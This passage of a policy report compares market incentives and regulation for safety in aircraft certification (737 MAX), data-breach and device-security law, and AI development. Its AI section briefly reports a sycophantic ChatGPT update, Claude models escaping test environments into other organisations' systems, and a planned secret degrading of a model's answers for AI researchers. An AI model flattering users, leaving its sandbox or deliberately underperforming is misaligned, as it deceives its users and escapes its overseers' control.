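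This result differs from the evidence on medical devices, where makers seemed to improve safety after they became more exposed to lawsuits. The two findings are compatible because patients can do little to make an implant safer, while a pilot can decide not to fly at night. The aircraft study also holds design fixed, so it can't show whether makers would build less safe aircraft if the law protected them from the day of sale.

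### How the 737 MAX passed certification

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new. The FAA had certified the model in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of a design it first approved in 1967.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. On the Indonesian flight, it did so more than 20 times.

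The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what Boeing withheld. Democratic staff wrote the report, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Its main findings on disclosure include:

- Boeing did not tell MAX pilots that MCAS existed.
- In 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid closer certification and more pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.
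- A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not have to share the result, and did not.
- In 2016 another employee who represented the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Nobody passed them on to the agency.
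- An alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew this.

Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful late in development. The software could originally move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speeds. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing did not send them a revised safety assessment. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. Under that rating, the rules allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor.

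The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation arrangements did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. The process therefore failed even though both sides largely followed it, because the FAA's judgement depended on Boeing's information and assumptions.

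### Why neither the market nor certification prevented the crashes

Airlines are expert buyers, but they could not demand a safer MCAS because they did not know about it. Their demands made the problem worse by giving Boeing a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. They wanted a more efficient 737 that their existing pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing was racing to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training.

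The eventual penalty was about $20 billion in direct costs, which Boeing could afford. But liability and reputation deter a firm only in proportion to the risk it perceives, so they cannot make up for a firm badly underestimating that risk. If managers thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that MCAS would cause a disaster on this scale, the expected loss would be $20 million, while a discount of $1 million each on 200 aircraft would cost $200 million.

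Investors also learned little from the first crash. Boeing's shares fell at first, then reached a record high in early March 2019, days before the second crash. Much of the later cost came from regulators around the world grounding the aircraft, as with the DC-10 in 1979.

Certification is meant to have someone other than the maker check the maker's assumptions, so it could have corrected Boeing's underestimate, but the people best placed to check worked for Boeing. The rules for derivative aircraft also gave Boeing a reason to present a new system as a minor change. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

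The 737 MAX case shows that delegated certification adds little safety where the manufacturer controls the information and the regulator does not test the key assumptions. This one failure doesn't show that certification in general adds little. Airliner crashes were already very rare by 2018, and nobody records the dangerous designs that engineers abandon because they would never pass.

### The 2020 reform and the powers returned to Boeing

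Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees represent it, and limits the FAA's ability to delegate certification of critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions address the specific failures in the MAX case, but they work only if the agency has enough skilled staff to use them. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure even during the MAX's recertification.

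The FAA has since returned one important power to Boeing in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA takes over airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft |
| 2022 | It does the same for the 787, because of production problems |
| May 2025 | It renews Boeing's general authority to do delegated work for three years |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates in alternate weeks |
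| July 2026 | Boeing again issues them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

The FAA (2025) introduced alternating weeks for some aircraft, with Boeing's inspectors doing the final checks one week and the government's the next. If Boeing's inspectors were more lenient, they should have reported fewer faults, but the FAA says the two sets of findings were comparable over eight months. That is reasonable evidence that Boeing's final checks were sound during the trial, though its inspectors knew the agency was comparing their findings with its own.

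Having the government issue airworthiness certificates had not guaranteed safety either. In January 2024, when the FAA was issuing the certificate for every 737 MAX, a panel blew off a nearly new one in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA then limited production to 38 aircraft a month and had raised the cap to 47 by summer 2026. A final inspection may be too late to find a fault hidden behind a finished wall, which supports the agency's plan to move inspectors to earlier stages of production.

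The returned power covers individual aircraft, not the approval of designs, as the magazine Airways explains, so the trial provides little evidence about the kind of failure that caused the two crashes. The FAA has become more demanding about designs. When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' reactions. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and an engine anti-icing system that could overheat.

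The MAX 10 followed in October 2026. Ryan calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, but Congress had exempted it and the MAX 7 from one of them in return for extra equipment. That requirement barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. The extra equipment includes a computed angle-of-attack reading to supplement the sensors and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings (Federal Register, 2025). New MAX aircraft must have it from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

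The FAA has also yet to reform the rule that gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021. The FAA accepted all of them, but two remain open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs.

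## Software security: breach disclosure and product rules

A company can lose millions of customers' records without anyone noticing for months, whereas an airline cannot hide a crash. Software had also reached almost every home and business by the time any general law required makers to secure it before sale. The first broad American mandates, from 2003, only required firms to tell people when someone had obtained their data. Rules on the security of ordinary connected products followed in the 2020s.

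### What a firm loses after a breach

In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that thieves had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, the largest home-improvement retailer in the United States. The company apparently had not known about the thefts. It later estimated that the thieves took 56 million card numbers over several months.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punished Home Depot for its breach. The breach affected every store, so they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main rival, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could switch easily only if a Lowe's was nearby. Using 20 weeks of debit-card sales, they found no fall in revenue at the stores near a Lowe's relative to the others. The result was the same when they changed the three-mile cutoff.

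The result rules out a collapse like the one in Odwalla's juice sales, but not a moderate loss. The margin of error on sales runs from a fall of about 16 percent to a rise of about 19 percent. The range for the number of visits is narrower, from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 7 percent. Home Depot sold roughly $80 billion of goods in its stores that year, so even a 5 percent fall, if it lasted a year, would have cost it about $4 billion in sales. The comparison also misses any loss of customers that was equal in both groups of stores.

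Home Depot does not seem to have expected a boycott. When it warned investors about the breach, it listed lawsuits, liabilities and repairs, but not lost customers. Thieves had used similar malware against the retailer Target in 2013, but the publicity about that breach did not lead Home Depot to protect itself in time.

Investors react mildly too. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues) cites a 2019 review which found that public firms lose only about 0.3 percent of their share value after a breach, apart from a few catastrophic cases. An older study of 225 breaches found a loss of 2.1 percent within two days. The 0.3 percent loss is about a quarter of the loss in share value at a meat company after a recall for a health hazard.

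### Why the pressure is weak

Buyers cannot see how secure a company's systems are. Hydari and colleagues argue that buyers learn little even from news of a breach, because it barely changes their estimate of the chance of another one. Buyers also cannot tell whether a competitor is any safer. The company itself may not know how secure it is if it has spent too little on finding out.

Much of the harm from a breach also falls on someone other than the firm that lost the data. A 2006 industry survey estimated that identity theft had 8.9 million victims in 2005, with an average of $6,383 stolen per victim. Victims paid $422 of that on average, and banks and merchants absorbed most of the rest. The bank that refunds a stolen card is usually not the shop that lost the number. This weakens the argument, which critics of disclosure laws have based on such figures, that business already bears the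 cost and needs no further incentive. Victims can also suffer harm that a refund does not cover. Pang and Vance (2025) study one such harm, the refusal of mortgage applications, in *Breached and Denied*.

Insecure devices can hurt people who have no connection with the maker or the buyer. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying common factory passwords. Attackers used them to flood other companies' servers with traffic, which made several major websites unreachable. The cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to complain.

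Courts have done little to fill the gap, because American judges often dismiss breach lawsuits when customers cannot show a concrete injury. Where the law clearly assigns the loss, this seems to affect security. US law makes a card issuer prove that the customer authorised a disputed charge, whereas British banks in the early 1990s could insist that their systems were infallible and blame the customer. The security researcher Ross Anderson reported in 1994 that American banks spent less on security than British ones and got better results. In his account, British banks were spending money to show that they had been diligent.

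The card industry later wrote its own security standard, first released in December 2004, and required merchants who accept cards to follow it. Hydari and colleagues think the issuers' liability helped bring this about. If so, the standard is a product of market incentives, but not evidence of what firms would do without courts or consumer law.

### What disclosure laws require

California passed the first general breach-disclosure law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. By 2018 every state had one. A firm that loses names together with details such as social security or card numbers must tell the people concerned. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes two ways these laws could reduce harm. Firms may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment and cost of sending notices. People who receive a notice may protect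 themselves, for example by cancelling a card or freezing their credit file.

The second route can reduce identity theft without any firm becoming more secure, so a fall in identity theft is weak evidence that a disclosure law makes firms invest in security. Studies of the firms themselves are more useful for that question.

### Newer servers and new staff

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, measured security by the age of the software that runs a firm's website, because old versions contain flaws that hackers already know about. The study followed 213,810 American firms from 2000 to 2018 using data from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of web pages and records which software version each site was running.

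The estimate of the California law's effect comes from a much smaller group, about 15,000 websites. They belonged to firms with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, and ran Apache, a free server program that administrators had to update themselves. The restriction to local firms matters because the law protects Californians wherever the company is based, so a national retailer in Ohio had to comply but an Ohio restaurant probably did not.

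After the law, the Californian firms ran software 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than they otherwise would have. Their software was about a year and a half old on average, so the difference was 10 to 15 days. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the difference was 7 to 8 percent. Users of Microsoft's server showed no significant change, but the data include only major versions of that program and would miss most security updates.

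Such a small change would prevent few breaches. In the study's model, software that is 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer is associated with only 0.3 to 0.5 percent lower odds of a successful hack. That relationship may not be causal, since firms that update promptly are probably careful in other ways. Only one state changed its law, so anything else that affected Californian firms in those years could have produced a two-week gap. Server age is also just one part of security, so firms may have done more in other areas.

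Bana and colleagues found that firms that had suffered a breach became about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, with a similar increase for lawyers and public-relations staff. Breaches of paper records had no effect on cybersecurity hiring. When a breach attracted more news coverage and online searches, firms shifted their hiring towards security. Publicity can therefore lead firms to invest in security, but most breaches get little publicity. The study also covers what firms do after a breach, but a disclosure law adds most if it makes firms act before one.

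### Whether breaches became rarer

The two most direct studies of this question disagree. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, compared firms as their states passed notification laws in different years and found significantly fewer breaches afterwards. Breaches fell more among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data. Firms subject to a law were also more likely to appoint executives with technology expertise and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

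Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also used difference-in-differences and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, nor in later misuse of the data. They describe these as precise estimates of no effect, which hold across types of firm, breach and law. They attribute this to inconsistent standards in the state laws and too little information reaching the public.

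Disclosure laws are hard to study because they change which breaches researchers can see. In this invented example, a law prevents a fifth of all breaches but also forces firms to reveal more of those that still occur.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that happen | 100 | 80 |
| Share that becomes public | 40% | 75% |
| Breaches a researcher can count | 40 | 60 |

The count of reported breaches rises by half although actual breaches fell by 20 percent. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for this reason. Estimating the count precisely does not help, because it is the wrong quantity. This bias makes laws look less effective than they are, so it could hide a benefit in Greenwood and Vaaler's results, but it cannot easily explain the fall that Kim and colleagues found.

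It is also hard to decide when a law begins to affect a firm. Suppose a retailer is based in Ohio and sells in all 50 states. It has had to notify Californian customers of breaches since 2003, and once it does, it can hardly keep a breach secret from everyone else. A study that treats the retailer as unaffected until Ohio passes its own law will find little change that year. According to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024), Greenwood and Vaaler took their breach data from a database that starts in 2005. Their data therefore don't cover the years before the California law, which may have had the largest effect on national firms.

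The two studies may also disagree because they sampled different firms. Information on executives and computer controls exists mainly for companies listed on the stock market, so the results of Kim and colleagues probably apply best to large firms. Murciano-Goroff also found the strongest response among larger firms. A law that influences large firms but not the thousands of small ones could produce a fall in one sample and no change in another. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running both methods on the same firms.

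### Identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. They used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. An earlier version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2 percent, as Schneier reported at the time in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

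Complaints are a better measure than counts of breaches because the law does not require victims to file them. But a breach notice may lead someone to check their accounts, discover a theft and report it, which would make the law look less effective. Many victims also never learn how the thief got their details (56 percent did not know in one telephone survey), so it is hard to separate thefts that a firm could have prevented from those that began with a stolen letter.

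State laws differ in their provisions, and *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) estimates the effect of each type. It compares a state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that lacked it and had a similar record of identity theft before the adoption.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | Down about 5% |
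| Duty to tell credit-reporting agencies too | Down about 8% |
| Fixed deadline for notices | Down about 9% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator too | Down about 10% |
| Duty applies even if the data were encrypted | Down about 10% |
| Duty applies even if the firm sees little risk of harm | Up about 5% |

Regulators and credit agencies can investigate a firm or watch for fraud, while most customers who get a letter do nothing. That may be why notifying regulators and credit agencies helps more than notifying customers alone. The increase in the last row could mean that people ignore notices once they receive too many, or that people who get more notices report more of the thefts they suffer. In the second case, the provision did no harm.

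States may add several provisions in the same amendment, so the separate figures are less reliable than the general pattern. States also varied widely around these averages, and reports rose in some. Still, the table suggests that a duty to disclose adds more when the information goes to somebody with the power to act on it.

### Encryption as a way out of the duty

Many states exempt firms from notifying anyone if the lost data were encrypted (scrambled so that only someone with a key can read them). Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied how 4,325 American hospitals responded to these exemptions between 2005 and 2008.

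In states whose breach disclosure laws gave a blanket exemption for encrypted data, the share of hospitals with encryption software rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it. In states whose laws did not, it rose from 50 to 54 percent, so the exemption seems to have added about 10 percentage points. An exemption made no additional difference in states that excluded hospitals from their laws altogether, which is good evidence that hospitals were responding to the exemption itself.

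However, Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised hospitals' chance of a publicised data loss, which was about 1.9 percent a year, by 1.5 percentage points. The increase came from lost equipment and from fraud by employees. They tentatively suggest that staff who believe the data are safe may take less care of a laptop, and that managers may watch less closely who can open the files, much like offsetting behaviour among drivers. In one case, a thief stole a laptop holding the details of 28,400 patients from a nurse who had kept the username and password with it.

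An increase that large is hard to attribute to carelessness alone. The study also counts incidents rather than harm, and losing an encrypted laptop is much less serious than losing an unencrypted one. It recorded only eight hacks of hospitals, too few to show whether encryption protects against remote attacks. In the survey, hospitals reported whether they used encryption, but not how much of their data it covered.

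Legislatures rewarded firms for having encryption software by exempting encrypted data from disclosure, and more firms came to have it. Some exemptions applied even if the thief also had the key. Kesari found that identity theft fell by about 10 percent where the duty to disclose breaches covered encrypted data, which suggests that a narrower exemption works better.

### Required and voluntary spending

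Security spending required by law may achieve less than the same amount spent voluntarily. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, examined this with data on 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. They separated proactive investments, made before any breach, from reactive ones, made after a breach. They estimated how each type changed the rate of later security failures and whether legal pressure altered the effect.

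Proactive investment was associated with fewer failures, while reactive investment made no clear difference. In a version of the model based on the cost of the security tools, each unit of proactive spending reduced the failure rate by about 4 percent where no law applied, but only about 1 percent where one did. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* gives the usual interpretation, which is that an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy it and neglect to analyse its own threats.

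The gap may have other causes. Hospitals that invest without pressure may be better run, while a law brings in reluctant ones that use the same tools less well. The average return would then fall even though no hospital's security got worse. In the same model, a law is also associated with a failure rate almost 80 percent lower for an organisation with no proactive spending. If the law had already prevented many failures, further spending had fewer left to prevent. The figures therefore support the claim that spending under legal pressure prevents fewer failures per dollar, but they don't show that hospitals would be safer without the law.

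The law in this sector also mandates breach disclosure, and the spending in the study did not consist of purchases required by statute. The study may therefore provide little evidence about rules that require a specific precaution.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a separate study of 243 hospitals, addresses that question more directly. Kroll (2014), the security company that helped supply the data, reports that compliance with federal rules improved protection among the worst hospitals. Organisations that maintained a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their spending. The improvement among the worst hospitals resembles the pattern among carmakers in Brazil, where a legal minimum would most change the firms that do least voluntarily.

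Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) attribute the difference to how hospitals adopt security, since all of them had to meet a legal baseline. Some hospitals make it part of their daily work, and others adopt it largely for show. Bana and colleagues, who borrow the distinction, compare the two to an alarm system and a sticker that advertises one. They report that adoption for show prevented fewer breaches. A regulator who counts security tools will record both kinds of adoption as compliance.

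### Britain's rules for connected devices

Since 29 April 2024, a British law has set minimum security requirements for consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as cameras, speakers and televisions. It imposes three main duties, only one of which directly changes the device.

| Duty on the maker | What a buyer gets |
|---|---|
| No shared or easily guessed factory passwords | A device that is harder to take over |
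| Publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and say when people who report one will hear back | A policy on a website |
| Publish how long the device will receive security updates | A date to compare before buying |

Britain's password rule deals with the weakness that Mirai exploited. An inspector can check it by buying the device and switching it on, so a maker cannot satisfy it with paperwork alone. But some of the improvement that British buyers received may have come from a California law, which has required connected devices to have either a unique password or a forced change at first use since January 2020. A maker that redesigned a camera for California had little reason to keep the old version for Britain.

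The duty on updates sets no minimum period. A maker can comply by publishing a commitment to a very short period, which it cannot later shorten. This may help buyers who compare dates, and it gives them a definite commitment to hold the maker to. It does not protect other people from a camera whose owner accepted only a year of updates.

The duty to publish a contact for reporting security flaws allows the best comparison with voluntary action, because Britain tried that approach first. In October 2018 the government published a voluntary code of practice for makers with 13 guidelines, including one on disclosure of flaws. A public disclosure policy requires little more than a web page and someone to read the messages, but yearly surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about 10 percent of makers worldwide had one in 2018 and about 27 percent in 2022.

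That is strong evidence that market incentives and a voluntary code were too weak to make the practice universal quickly. Policies were already spreading before the duty applied, though some makers may have been preparing for a law that the government announced well in advance. The surveys also include makers that may not sell in Britain, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

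A vulnerability disclosure policy is only the first step. After a researcher reports a flaw, the maker still has to read the report, fix the software and deliver the fix to devices already in people's homes. A maker could publish a contact address and ignore the reports sent to it. The share of reported flaws that makers repair, and how long the repairs take, would be much better evidence of additional safety than the share of makers with a policy.

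The maximum penalty is large, at £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which enforces the law, can also order a firm to stop selling a product or to recall it. But a small importer that sells through an online marketplace and can reappear under another name faces these sanctions only if someone finds it.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

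The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further by regulating how makers design and maintain their products. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, but exempts products with their own safety laws, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the act applies in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The act enters into force |
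| September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| December 2027 | New products must meet the full requirements before sale |

Under the full requirements, a maker must assess a product's security risks, ship it with secure settings and without known exploitable flaws, and keep a list of its software components. It must then fix flaws for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. This minimum is the clearest difference from the British law, which requires makers to state when support will end but doesn't set how long it must last.

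Makers of most products can assess their own compliance, but an outside body must check products whose failure could do more damage, such as firewalls. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty requires a maker to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It applies to products already on the market as well as new ones. Unlike the first American disclosure laws, it sends the information to officials who can coordinate a response, and laws with that feature did better in Kesari's estimates. But a maker has to report only what it knows about, so the duty could also give a careless firm a reason not to look for attacks.

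Well before the act's deadline, some large phone makers promised more than its five-year minimum of support. Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 in October 2023, and Samsung made a similar promise for its Galaxy S24 in January 2024. The companies may have been preparing for the act, which the European Commission had proposed in September 2022, but they were also competing for buyers who keep expensive phones longer, and the EU was preparing separate rules on phone durability. The act will probably add little to the length of support for these phones. It could add much more for a cheap camera or doorbell, whose buyers seldom ask about updates and whose maker earns nothing from the device after selling it.

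Those promises also make phones safer only if the later patches arrive. Printing a longer support period on the box in 2024 did not change the phone inside, but a patch in 2030 would make it safer than an unpatched phone.

The act's effect will be hard to measure because the act applies in every EU country on the same day, and makers will probably sell many of the redesigned products elsewhere too. The EU is also changing its product liability rules at almost the same time. The revised rules treat software as a product, so software makers will face strict liability for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of private data in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If researchers find safer products in 2028, they will struggle to tell whether the standard or the liability rules made the difference. The same problem arises with the American medical devices that lost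 both review and legal protection in the 1990s.

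## What AI developers do for safety without a legal duty

Frontier AI developers' incentives to prevent harm are weak in some of the same ways as companies' incentives to prevent data breaches. Customers cannot inspect a model's safeguards, and the worst harm a model could do would fall mostly on people who never bought it. But developers also depend on scarce specialists who, like their large corporate customers, can leave for a competitor, and they attract press coverage when something goes wrong.

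### Harms that customers notice

Developers react quickly to faults that customers can see. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days.

Many business customers feared that artists or publishers would sue them for copyright infringement over material a model produced. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to cover such claims for their business customers. No law required this, and competition spread the practice.

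Customers can also push back against a developer's restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to a weaker model to reduce the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company also planned to secretly make the model perform worse for people using it to develop frontier AI, then changed course. Reputation evidently influences Anthropic, but the people with the most reason to complain were users who would have received worse answers.

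Lawsuits seem to influence AI developers when there is an identifiable victim. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI launched parental controls the next month. Journalists and officials were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason.

The evidence on whether pressure from staff leads developers to do more for safety is mixed. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. After press reports that month, OpenAI dropped contract terms that could have cost departing employees their shares if they criticised it. But it also dissolved Leike's team. The effect of the pressure on employees' freedom to speak is clearer than its effect on OpenAI's safety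 spending.

### Harms that fall on other people

Some harm from AI models already reaches people and organisations that never bought them, and who therefore cannot punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents.

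A catastrophe could also do more damage than any developer can pay for, and the precaution formula implies that a firm ignores harm beyond its own assets. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost the world $10 trillion, OpenAI's shareholders could lose at most about 7 percent of that.

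Insurance adds little safety at this scale. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and insurers that use them have no reason to check precautions against the risks they exclude.

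There is no standard public measure of what developers spend on safety, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives a partial figure. It says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, or about 1 percent of the nearly $20 billion in annual revenue that Gallagher reports for early 2026. This planned spending is substantial for a single safety activity.

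### The competition argument

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to competitors that don't. Each developer could therefore want everyone to test more but still gain by testing less itself.

In a hypothetical example, two equal developers each decide whether to run extra tests. Each earns $10 billion if they make the same choice. If only one runs the tests, it loses $4 billion of that to the other. The expected cost of a disaster to each developer is $1 billion if both test, $3 billion if only one does and $5 billion if neither does.

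| A developer's result, in billions of dollars | Competitor runs the tests | Competitor skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Skips them | 14 − 3 = 11 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

A developer earns $2 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever its competitor does. Both developers therefore skip them and earn $5 billion each, although they would have earned $9 billion each if both had tested. A legal penalty of $3 billion for skipping would make testing the better choice for both.

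Whether developers test without a law depends on how much business moves to the faster developer. Skipping the tests gains a developer $4 billion in sales and costs it $2 billion in added risk. If only $1 billion of business moved, both would test without any law. Those who trust the market are in effect assuming that the real amount is small, or that buyers would switch to the more careful developer.

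OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Copying good practice

Developers also copy each other's precautions, which is the best evidence for the view that mandates add little safety. Anthropic (2026) says that after it published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI's appeared in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. Some companies also added filters like Anthropic's, which block help with biological weapons. According to Gallagher, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

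Governments deserve some of the credit for the frameworks. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit six months later, many companies promised to publish frameworks. The filters are better evidence of voluntary effort, because a framework is cheap to publish, while filters cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. But Anthropic says it introduced its stricter safeguards, including the filters, at reasonable cost, so their spread mainly shows that developers copy precautions they can afford.

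### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic took a more expensive precaution by withholding its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged the model so good at hacking that this would be dangerous. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

Anthropic gave up sales while competitors kept selling, which the simple version of the competition argument would not predict. But the restriction also benefited Anthropic commercially, because it advertised the model's power and protected the large companies that Anthropic wants as customers. About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. The restriction therefore only delayed wider access to this class of model, though the delay could still be valuable if the selected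 organisations used it to fix serious flaws.

### Letting outside evaluators in

Outside evaluators have usually worked under terms set by the developer. When the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a confidentiality agreement and needed the company's approval to publish (METR, 2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify the company's safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to Amodei's promise with a similar one, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire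 as assessors.

The terms vary considerably, as accounts by EconoTimes (2026), Apollo Research (2026) and Transluce show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
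| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's step because nobody forced the company to take it, but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, so the current terms may be a first stage.

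Anthropic's terms are more generous, but competition still limits what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than its October announcement described. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

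*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and the organisation shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The objection is strong on METR's authority, since METR cannot stop a release. It is weaker on information, because METR can tell the public what it found and what Anthropic removed, and a sudden end to its access would also be a warning.

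### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that commitment.

Anthropic gives three reasons, which it says combined to make the old policy unworkable:

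- Thresholds were hard to judge. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high either.
- US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so the federal government was not going to impose similar limits on everyone.
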